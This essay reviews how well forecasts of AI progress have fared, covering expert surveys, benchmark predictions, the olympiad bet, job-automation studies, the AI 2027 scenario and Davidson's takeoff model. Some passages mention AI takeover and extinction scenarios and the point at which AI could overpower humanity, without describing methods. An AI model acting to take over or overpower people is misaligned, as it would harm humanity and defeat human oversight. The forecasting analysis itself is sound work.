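Telephone banking seems to be arriving later than forecast, though the evidence is thin. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, and admitted that it still needed the staff. One bank's mistake is weak evidence of what the best system could do. The condition about not annoying customers is also hard to check, because banks have little reason to publish how their systems perform on it. The bestseller forecast is hard to check too. Sales depend on the author's name and the publisher's marketing, so a book can be "good enough" for the list and never appear on it.

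### The errors in mathematics

The Putnam competition is a six-hour exam for North American undergraduates, with twelve problems worth ten points each. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. At the next exam, on 6 December 2025, an official proctor gave the company Axiom the problems as each half began. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's program, AxiomProver, solved all twelve, eight of them within the exam time.

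*LEAP* (2026) describes three systems that have solved all twelve problems from the 2025 competition, in total running times of 822 to 3,889 minutes. Students get 360 minutes. If "as well as the best human entrants" includes matching their speed, these runs don't qualify, but the survey set a time limit for laundry and none for this task. On the ordinary reading, which ignores speed, AI reached the milestone about 24 years earlier than forecast.

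The language models in the successful systems needed software that let them test a proof, see where it failed and try again. When the LEAP researchers had two models write the computer-checked proofs in one go, neither solved any of the problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

According to the timeline in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 and named no human authors. An internal model had produced them from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were still unverified at release, and within days OpenAI withdrew three for a sign error and revised fourteen. If correct, many of the results would be publishable in top journals. This looks like the routine, autonomous proving that the survey described, 33 years ahead of the 2016 forecast and 19 ahead of the 2023 one. But the survey also required the AI to come up with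 the theorems, and it is less clear that a model working through a stock of problems does that.

The question about long-unsolved problems includes the phrase "without more input from humans", which, read strictly, rules out the Riemann proof. It also rules out the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released in November. With heavy help from AI, they showed that a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds with no outside force acting on it.

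In September a large swarm of OpenAI's agents had proved the same thing for a fluid pushed by an outside force, which comes much closer to the survey's wording. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* considers the version with a force much easier and less interesting, and mathematicians dispute who deserves the credit. The survey's question didn't require a Millennium Prize problem, though. Any long-standing unsolved problem from a list would count, and OpenAI's model produced its October results from thousands of problems. It is hard to read the question in a way that puts the answer later than 2026.

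### Right within mathematics, wrong between fields

In 2023 respondents expected a robot to wire a house in 2040, AI to prove publishable theorems in 2045, and AI to solve a famous open problem in 2050. AI appears to have reached both mathematical milestones while house-wiring robots were still a distant prospect, even though respondents expected the wiring to come first.

The 2016 forecasts did little better. Five of the tasks in the table have a fairly clear order: the essay, the Putnam competition, the race, mathematical research and then laundry, which is still to come. The respondents put five of the ten possible pairs in the right order, which is what we would expect from tossing a coin. This sample is biased, because people in 2026 tend to talk about the tasks that surprised them.

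Within mathematics, forecasters predicted the right order. Respondents in 2016 put the Putnam competition before research, and respondents in 2023 put publishable theorems before famous open problems. But the forecasts put almost ten years between matching the best Putnam entrants and doing research, and the actual gap was less than one year. Comparing the difficulty of two mathematical tasks is easier than judging whether proving a theorem is harder for a machine than folding a shirt.

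The surveys also show how people revised their forecasts as the evidence changed, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues compared answers from respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers. The date for AI writing a bestseller moved about six years closer, but the date for it proving publishable theorems didn't move. Respondents seem to have treated language models as evidence about AI's ability to write but not about its ability to prove theorems. Similarly, participants in the study by Vafa and colleagues mostly generalised from one question to others on related subjects.

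By 2023, forecasters had revised their timelines for easier mathematics and no longer put success in the Putnam competition more than ten years away. But they had seven years of progress to learn from by then, and AI succeeded two years later.

### How Levermore scored the milestones

The nine tasks in the table were chosen because they are interesting, so they may not be representative. In February 2023, Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. "Feasible" means that a lab could do the task within a year, so Levermore assumed that anything a lab had publicly done by that month had been feasible a year earlier, about five and a half years after the survey. The respondents' probabilities implied that about 9 milestones would be feasible by then. Levermore judged that 10 were, and was 90 percent confident that the true number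 was between 7 and 15.

To score the forecasts, Levermore used the *Brier score*, which is the average squared error of a set of probabilities:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21 in the revised version of Levermore's post and 0.19 in the other version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*.

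Levermore then asked whether the forecasters would have done better by expecting faster or slower progress overall. Their general pace was about right, because shifting the dates either way makes the score worse. Making every date 1.5 times as far away raises it to 0.27, and bringing every date closer by the same factor raises it to 0.29.

To test whether the forecasters also knew something about the order, Levermore shuffled their forecasts so that each milestone received the dates meant for another. The score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that they did. But this was a single random shuffle, and Levermore's table has enough detail to calculate the average over all possible shuffles. For scoring, Levermore rounded each probability to 10, 50 or 90 percent, which left 24 milestones at 10 percent, seven at 50 and one at 90. The average score is 0.27, so the shuffle Levermore used scored worse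 than average.

A tougher comparison is with a forecaster who correctly guessed that about 9 of the 32 milestones would happen but had no idea which, and so gave each a 28 percent probability. That forecaster would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts did.

A simple count shows the same weakness. Of the eight milestones that respondents considered at least as likely as not, four had happened. Of the other 24, six had. The first group's success rate is twice as high, but a random choice of eight milestones would include at least four of the ten successes about one time in five. The respondents did know a little about the order, and the rounding probably hides some of what they knew, as Levermore points out.

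Levermore concluded that text and code had progressed faster than forecasters expected, and games and robotics more slowly. The four "likely" milestones that had not happened were folding laundry and three video game tasks: beating the best Starcraft players, beating people at new levels of Angry Birds, and learning Atari games in 20 minutes. The six "unlikely" ones that had happened included writing simple Python programs and answering both open-ended questions and questions that have no definite answer.

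The games may be a special case. The survey asked what labs could do, but Levermore counted only what they had publicly done, so some of these tasks may have been feasible even though no lab had tried them. DeepMind, for example, turned to other problems after its AlphaStar reached the top 0.2 percent of StarCraft players in 2019. This explanation doesn't apply to laundry, which companies have been trying to automate for years.

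Some of the verdicts are debatable. Levermore decided three months after the release of ChatGPT that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that met the milestone's conditions. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* disagreed with several judgements. The commenter's more serious point was that respondents to the 2022 survey had still predicted that several milestones were about five years away, and ChatGPT reached them within a few months. Those forecasts would score worse than the 2016 ones did in Levermore's assessment.

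Levermore expected that five more years would roughly double the evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a later forecasting survey that covered different questions over a much shorter period, the year 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Forecasting a benchmark one year ahead is an easier test of whether people know which abilities will come first, because the gaps between fields have less time to widen.

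### Four benchmarks that missed in different directions

AI forecasts can be far off even a year ahead. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on four standard tests. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their predictions with the actual scores.

| Test | What it measures | Forecast for June 2022 | Best result by then |
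|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | School competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Recognising small pictures that someone has altered to fool the machine | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9 percent when the forecasters started. They expected it to rise by about 6 points over the next year, and it rose by 43. They also predicted that AI would reach 52 percent in 2025, which seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt in 2021. Google's Minerva model came within two points of that figure three years early.

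Progress in resisting altered pictures was slower than the forecasters expected. If they had followed the popular advice to expect everything in AI sooner, they would have done better on three tests and worse on this one. Similarly, moving all the dates in the 2016 survey earlier or later makes its score worse. When forecasts are too early in some fields and too late in others, no single adjustment to the speed of progress can fix them, so a forecaster has to know something about the fields.

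Four tests are too few to tell whether forecasters generally underestimate AI's progress in mathematics or whether that one year was unusually good, but the olympiad soon provided another case.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually or in jumps, and looked for a question on which their views would produce different forecasts. They chose whether an AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits and with a system built before that year's contest. The olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Christiano, who published the terms in February 2022, put the chance at less than 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 percent.

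The winner would get one "bit" of credit, a unit from information theory, rather than money. Yudkowsky thought an AI gold twice as likely as Christiano did, so if an AI won gold, an onlooker who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. That factor of two is one bit. If no AI had won gold, the onlooker should have moved only slightly towards Christiano, by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

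Yudkowsky won at the last opportunity, in July 2025. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. Only 67 of the 630 human contestants got gold. OpenAI's model worked in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions with no internet or other tools.

Christiano made another prediction at the same time, giving a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, and none did. Christiano defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless that was geometry, or was algebra in a year when problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging). In those cases problem 3 would count instead. Neither model solved problem 6 in 2025. DeepMind's system solved problem 6 in 2024, but that year problem 6 was algebra and problem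 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted, and the system couldn't solve it. The system also needed up to three days for some of its solutions.

The bet shows more about how hard it is to forecast AI progress in mathematics than about whether that progress is sudden or gradual. Judging by their published numbers, both men thought AI would probably not win gold, and the winner had only committed to "more than 16 percent". Other forecasters were further off. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have outstanding records on other questions, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold by 2025, while subject experts gave it 8.6 percent. The superforecasters' general skill didn't make them more accurate than the experts.

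The result was not obviously a jump, either. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model, on how long top human solvers need per problem on successive tests: about a tenth of a minute on an early school-mathematics test, one minute on MATH, ten on the AIME (an American contest), and a hundred on the olympiad. AI had mastered these tests in that order, and quickly. An observer in 2022 could have predicted the order without having a good idea of the speed.

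Christiano also said in advance how losing the bet would change his wider forecasts. A gold by 2025 would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25 percent to about 40 percent. This is an unusually explicit estimate of how closely one ability is tied to the rest. He would treat the olympiad result as substantial evidence about AI in general, but would still put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 below half.

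### Which jobs did people expect to go first?

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published the most influential forecast about jobs, *The Future of Employment*, in 2013. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained an algorithm to predict the labels from nine features of each job, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it required, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They concluded that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk, "perhaps" within a decade or two.

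"The Future of Employment", a 2013 paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, predicted that well-paid and highly educated workers would be the safest from automation. It estimated a 4.7 percent chance of automation for mathematicians and 3.8 percent for writers, compared with 77 percent for dishwashers and 92 percent for shop assistants.

Ten years later the ranking looked very different. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, defined a task as *exposed* if a language model, or software built on one, could halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. On their broadest measure, human raters judged every task done by mathematicians and writers to be exposed, but no task done by dishwashers. Exposure generally rose with pay. The earlier and later studies agree on some jobs. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99 percent chance of automation, and in 2023 Felten,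 Raj and Seamans ranked them as the occupation most exposed to language models.

The reversal is partly a matter of definition. Eloundou and colleagues asked only about language models and software, so a manual job such as dishwashing would score low even if robots could do it. Calling a job exposed is also a much weaker claim than saying it can be automated. A mathematician whose tasks all take half as long with AI might keep the job and prove twice as many theorems.

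Frey and Osborne correctly predicted that manual dexterity would hold machines back, as Moravec had argued long before, but they wrongly expected the need for originality to do the same in writing and mathematics. Their headline estimate was also affected by the difference between automating a task and automating a whole job. In 2016 Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated that only 9 percent of American jobs were highly automatable, using data on the tasks individual workers do, which vary a lot between people with the same job title. Most jobs in the occupations Frey and Osborne had rated as high-risk included at least some tasks that machines were bad at.

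In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman predicted the order in which AI would gain abilities. Computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and do assembly-line work within ten. In the decades after that, they would do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries. The programs that read contracts and answer medical questions arrived on time. Scientific discovery came much earlier than he predicted, at least in mathematics. The date for assembly-line work is still five years away.

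A year later, when OpenAI announced its image generator DALL·E 2, Altman wrote that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would affect physical work first, then cognitive work, and perhaps some day creative work. He said it now seemed to be happening in the opposite order. The reversed order describes 2026 better than Frey and Osborne's list does. But language models and image generators already existed when Altman wrote this, so it was mostly an observation about the recent past.

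In 2016, AI researchers held a version of the conventional wisdom. They expected AI to match truck drivers and shop assistants first, surgeons later and AI researchers last. None of their predicted dates has passed yet, but they began to reconsider the order after ChatGPT. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, on the same trimmed averages that Grace and colleagues used for single tasks, the predicted date moved about 22 years closer for AI researchers and six years closer for surgeons, but did not move for truck drivers.

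Yet when the 2023 respondents were asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, more of them chose one in computing and mathematics than in any other category. This forecast may be better than it looks, even though AI's progress in mathematics over the following three years makes it seem one of the worst in the survey. AI can now prove theorems that no mathematician could, but mathematicians also decide which questions deserve years of work, supervise students and judge whether a 17-million-line proof has improved anyone's understanding. The respondents work in computing, and people tend to notice the awkward parts of their own job more than those of other people's. That could have biased their answers, or it could mean that only they have considered all the tasks the work involves.

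Radiology shows how much the two kinds of forecast can differ. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would be better at reading scans within five years. Machines did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places for radiologists. Radiologists also have to talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and deal with cases the software wasn't built for.

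## Is it possible, and worthwhile, to forecast the intermediate stages?

The surveys asked people to date tasks and jobs one at a time, and nobody had to explain how the world would get from one date to the next. In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, tried a more demanding method. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that all of it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued this way up to 2026. He called the result *What 2026 looks like*.

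Someone who forecasts year by year can't jump to the finished system, because each year has to start from the one before. They also find out how little they know. Kokotajlo wrote that he kept reaching points that seemed implausible, couldn't think of anything better, and moved on.

### A history of 2026, written in 2021

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo to see how it had held up. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had reviewed the story a year earlier. The table compares some of the story's claims with what happened.

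| Year in the story | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI companies earn enough to recover training costs "within a year or so" | Right |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
| 2025 | "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore"; developers make them run longer instead | Right |
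| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts | Largely happened in 2022 |
| 2026 | "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Too low; more than a billion do |
| 2026 | The internet splits into separate territories, each with its own AI propaganda | Wrong |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims about the forecast's first three years and found 19 right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from seven right out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. Claims about technology were generally more accurate than claims about society.

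It is hard to know how impressive this is. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and some of the claims are vague, such as "The hype is building". Reviewers can disagree even about more definite claims, such as Kokotajlo's prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. The 2025 evaluation counted this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier treated it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed with Collier.

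The story never mentions mathematics, which is a large gap in a forecast of which abilities would come first. The AI of 2026 plays video games with people, chats about the game, orders toothpaste and offers political opinions. Programming appears mainly as something people in 2022 hope an assistant will do for them, such as building a professor's website.

The gap in the story probably comes from a wrong guess about training. Kokotajlo expected developers to turn chatbots into agents by training them on games, beginning with Diplomacy. He told Collier that companies instead used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. Either method might have produced an assistant that can work for a long time on its own, so he was right about the general stage. But the choice of training problems affects which abilities improve fastest, and the story would have misled anyone who relied on it to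 predict that.

Kokotajlo thinks he could have avoided part of this mistake with simple arithmetic. He had reasoned that AI could already play games, so companies would add more games to the training data. He hadn't considered that processing video is expensive, or that an assistant able to play Minecraft would bring in little extra money.

The story also shows that people can agree about the intermediate stages and disagree about the end. In 2021 Kokotajlo's median date for advanced AI was around 2029, and his unfinished chapter on 2027 had AI taking over the world. He later noted that many readers who expected advanced AI to take more than twenty years had found the published chapters about right. They hadn't noticed that, to him, those chapters described a world on the verge of a takeover. Those readers would have scored just as well as he did up to 2026, so his good record is weaker evidence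 for his view of the end than it might seem.

### *AI 2027* and its first grades

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in the same style but with many more numbers. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates its own programming in 2027, and superintelligence follows later that year.

The group checked their predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, they calculated how fast actual progress had been compared with the scenario. One prediction concerned SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects that a model has to fix. The best score was 72 percent when the group wrote the scenario, and they expected 85 percent by the middle of 2025. The score reached 74.5 percent, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13, so progress was about a fifth as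 fast as predicted.

OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales, scaled up to a full year) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Investors valued the leading company at $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The group's estimate of *uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research, was well below its forecast, mainly because the group decided it had set the starting value too high.

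The group concluded that overall progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of them concern computing power, so the group averaged within each category first. At 65 percent, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

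That correction assumes that events will follow the story's order, only more slowly. But if revenue is ahead of the story and uplift is far behind it, events aren't following that order. Steinhardt's forecasters had the same trouble with their four benchmarks. A discussion on the blog Second Thoughts points out that, by the *AI 2027* group's own estimate, uplift was only 17 percent of what they had predicted, and that the 65 percent figure mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. The shortfall in uplift matters because nearly everything dramatic in *AI 2027* happens after AI takes over AI research.

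The grading changed the group's forecasts in both directions. The group moved them later during 2025. Then, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the forecasts only slightly.

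### Many numbers at once

A scenario ties all its numbers to one storyline. With separate survey questions, a forecaster's predictions about hacking can be checked independently of those about mathematics. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of this kind, in which 421 people forecast how AI would do in 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

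| Test | What the model has to do | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
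| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a much better result than the 2016 survey's, though the forecasters had some help. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 percent on FrontierMath and 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified. According to the AI Futures Project, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts after the announcement. For them, reaching 40 percent in mathematics was a much smaller step than it appears in the table.

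The largest miss was in hacking. Epoch AI suggests, based on the reasons forecasters gave, that some ignored the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test that made their models look dangerous, so part of their error was about companies' behaviour rather than AI's abilities.

Forecasts of real-world effects were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The median forecaster gave a 30 percent chance that AI would reach OpenAI's "high" level of risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI judged that it did, because models could now give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

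These forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but those who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner. Their accuracy is therefore little evidence for what the AI Futures Project described as a naive reading, that HLMI is on track for 2030. A person can expect high scores and still expect HLMI late, if they think the scores are weak evidence about the rest of human work. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who argues that AI will take decades, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who expects it much sooner. They differ mainly on how to interpret benchmarks. To find out which of them is right, we'd need questions on which they expect different answers, and on most benchmark questions they don't.

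Other panels have been less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an expert panel's late-2025 forecasts for the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

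The miss is real, but it is based on very few problems. A commenter explained that the set contained only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The experts' forecast for 2026 was equivalent to solving about two of the 15.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a broader measure, the *time horizon*. This is the research group METR's estimate of the longest software task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which models succeed at least 80% of the time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's forecast for the end of the year as 3.4 hours. While the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, 18 minutes short of that forecast with seven months of the year left.

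The pace of *AI 2027* implies a time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. If that means 120 hours, the horizon would have had to double more than five times between May and December. The experts almost certainly forecast too little progress, but the actual figure in May was still far closer to their forecast than to the scenario's.

Questions like these also take a lot of work to write. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that forecasting works best with clear definitions, which are hard to produce for AI. One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions about a vague idea and combine the answers into an index. This takes more work, and Sempere adds that very similar questions can be dull to answer.

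A survey can also reveal gaps only between the abilities it covers. All five benchmarks in the 2025 survey involve work on a computer, so someone could have predicted every score exactly and still learned nothing about when a robot would fold laundry.

### From 20 percent of tasks to all of them

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tried to calculate how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Tasks were weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year, and that there are enough chips to run all the copies of the AI they would need. AI at the 20 percent level could already add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion.

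The calculation treats the middle as a journey:

years = distance ÷ speed

Davidson measured the distance in effective compute, which Aschenbrenner's chart also uses. His best guess was that developers would need 10,000 times as much for the second kind of AI as for the first, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times as much was possible.

Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for this guess is thin. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing as training GPT-2. If getting from 20 percent to 100 percent takes two more improvements of that size, the distance is 300 × 300, or almost five factors of ten. Comparisons with brains suggest a shorter distance. People whose brains are 10 percent larger score about five IQ points higher on average. Twenty-four such increases would make a brain about ten times as large and add about 120 points, which might cover the whole distance.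 For AI, that would correspond to only one or two factors of ten.

The speed depends on how fast developers improve their algorithms, how fast chips get cheaper, and how fast companies spend more on training. Together, Davidson estimated, these would add about half a factor of ten a year. Dividing four by a half gives eight years. A fuller economic model, and different assumptions, changed the answer a lot:

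| Assumptions | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple division, with people doing all the research | 8 |
| Fuller model, with people doing all the research | 12 |
| Fuller model, with AI doing a growing share of the research | 5 |
| Median when the model draws its assumptions at random many times | 3 |
| Range that covers the middle 80 percent of those runs | 0.8 to 12.5 |

AI's help with research makes the biggest difference. If AI does half of all research tasks, people can spend all their time on the other half, and twice as much gets done. In general, if AI does a fraction x of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). If there is also far more AI labour than there was human labour, Davidson's best guess is that the factor could be as high as 1/(1 − x)³, which is eight when AI does half the tasks. Each stage therefore speeds up the next, which shortens the intermediate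 period.

The median of the random runs is lower than the best guess of five years for two reasons. First, the distance to full automation can't be longer than the total effort it requires, and removing the combinations of assumptions that break this rule excludes many of the longest distances. Second, AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI would already be doing much of the research by the time it could do 20 percent of all work.

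Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares the result to skiing down Mount Everest, which is a bad idea even though the slope is gradual at every point. In Davidson's model, AI improves without sudden jumps, but the whole transition may take less time than a country needs to retrain workers such as accountants.

In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that most arguments for a short transition assume that intelligence is a single scale. Comparisons with brains, like Yudkowsky's line from the mouse to Einstein, leave out the possibility that AI is much better suited to some tasks than to others. AI doesn't sleep, can memorise enormous amounts, and learns fastest where data are plentiful and answers are easy to check. These advantages might let it do 20 percent of tasks long before it can do the rest. Similarly, people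 may have automated more than 80 percent of the mental work of 1700, when most people farmed, with machines that were nowhere near able to do all of it.

The more uneven AI is, the longer the intermediate period should last. Davidson put about a 40 percent chance on it lasting more than five years. But for it to last more than ten, the final tasks would have to be extremely hard, because AI was already improving quickly and would probably speed up.

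The model estimates how long the intermediate period will last, but not which particular abilities AI will have during it. Davidson borrows Moravec's picture of water rising over a landscape, with effective compute as the water, but the equations don't specify which abilities are in the valleys and so are reached first. The model can estimate when AI could do 30 percent of research, but not when AI will be better than people at deception, which Davidson lists among the strategically important things it can't predict. A later model from the AI Futures Project comes closer to giving an order. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists three stages: automating coding, automating "research taste" (judgement about which ideas are worth trying), and the intelligence explosion.

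Davidson's stages are also hard to check. Nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks, and firms keep inventing new ones, so economists might still be arguing about whether AI had reached 20 percent when it had already reached 60 percent.

### The case for forecasting only the end

Some people want an endpoint forecast because they need a deadline. *Broad Timelines*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attracted the complaint that "transformative AI" is too vague to forecast. The reply was that the forecast's purpose is to know when AI safety work has to be finished. A precise definition, such as AI that can replace people in 99 percent of fully remote jobs, leads forecasters to argue about how hard the last one percent is, which may have nothing to do with the deadline.

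This is a good argument against the strict endpoint, whose date depends on the slowest task, but a weaker one against describing the intermediate stages. If the deadline is the point at which AI could overpower humanity, it may well arrive while AI still can't do some human jobs. Davidson expected AI to be able to do more than 60 percent of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85 percent, before it became that dangerous. Predicting this deadline therefore means predicting when AI will gain a few particular abilities, which belong to the intermediate stages.

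Yudkowsky has argued that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate stages, and in some cases they are. We can't predict the moves of a game between a casual player and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, but we can predict that Stockfish will win. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, we can't say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is about one in a billion billion.

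In both cases, though, the easy prediction is about what will happen, while an endpoint forecast is about when. We can know that Stockfish will win without knowing whether it will take 20 moves or 60. Predicting that AI will some day do everything people can do might be as safe as predicting Stockfish's victory, but predicting that it will happen by 2047 wouldn't be.

Critics of Yudkowsky's argument add that a good theory of the end usually implies something about the middle. Climate scientists can't predict the weather in two months, but anyone who forecasts the climate of 2100 also has a forecast for 2040 and 2070, and we would distrust them if they didn't. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to point a telescope next week. A theory of superintelligence should likewise predict some of what comes before it, even if it can't predict everything.

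The record of past forecasts gives Yudkowsky some support. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on how many milestones AI would reach in the first few years, but not much better than chance on which ones. The general pace seems easier to forecast than the order. But this is a reason to trust forecasts of pace over a few years, whereas an endpoint forecast extends the pace over decades. When AI Impacts changed its question from tasks to jobs, the forecast endpoint moved by 69 years or more.

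Detailed stories can also feel more likely than they are. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote an extinction scenario for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's website warns readers not to fixate on it. According to the book's *Resources for Part II*, each choice in such a story may seem plausible in isolation, but a story contains many choices. The chance that all of them are right can be far lower than the chance that any single one is right, as with the ten tasks. Tversky and Kahneman found with their professional analysts that added detail can raise people's estimates when it should lower them.

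Kokotajlo accepts this point. He told Collier that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and that he writes scenarios to complement ordinary forecasts. Detail can also make a scenario harder to believe. Many readers dismissed *AI 2027* as science fiction. Collier reacted the same way to parts of it, but took it more seriously because of the 2021 story's track record. The danger of false confidence is greatest when someone reads a single story and never checks it, and much smaller when people treat the story as a list of claims and grade each one.

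Endpoint forecasts can't be checked for a long time. If one person expects HLMI in 2035 and another in 2060, neither has to admit a mistake before 2035. Forecasts with stages can be proved wrong much sooner. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) graded eight of the major predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay, which put AGI in 2027. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes contrary evidence harder to explain away.

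In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Lawfare argues that the risk of extinction depends partly on what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Weaker systems might cause accidents that frighten governments into acting, or they might help researchers make stronger systems safe. Either would change the outcome, and someone who thinks only about superintelligence would not think to consider them.

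### Which kind of forecast to use

An endpoint forecast that gives a range rather than a single year is useful to a safety researcher choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year one. It is also useful to a pension fund or a parent thinking about a child's career, because they need to know roughly how long most human work will last. They should ask several versions of the question, including one about jobs, because the answers depend so much on the wording.

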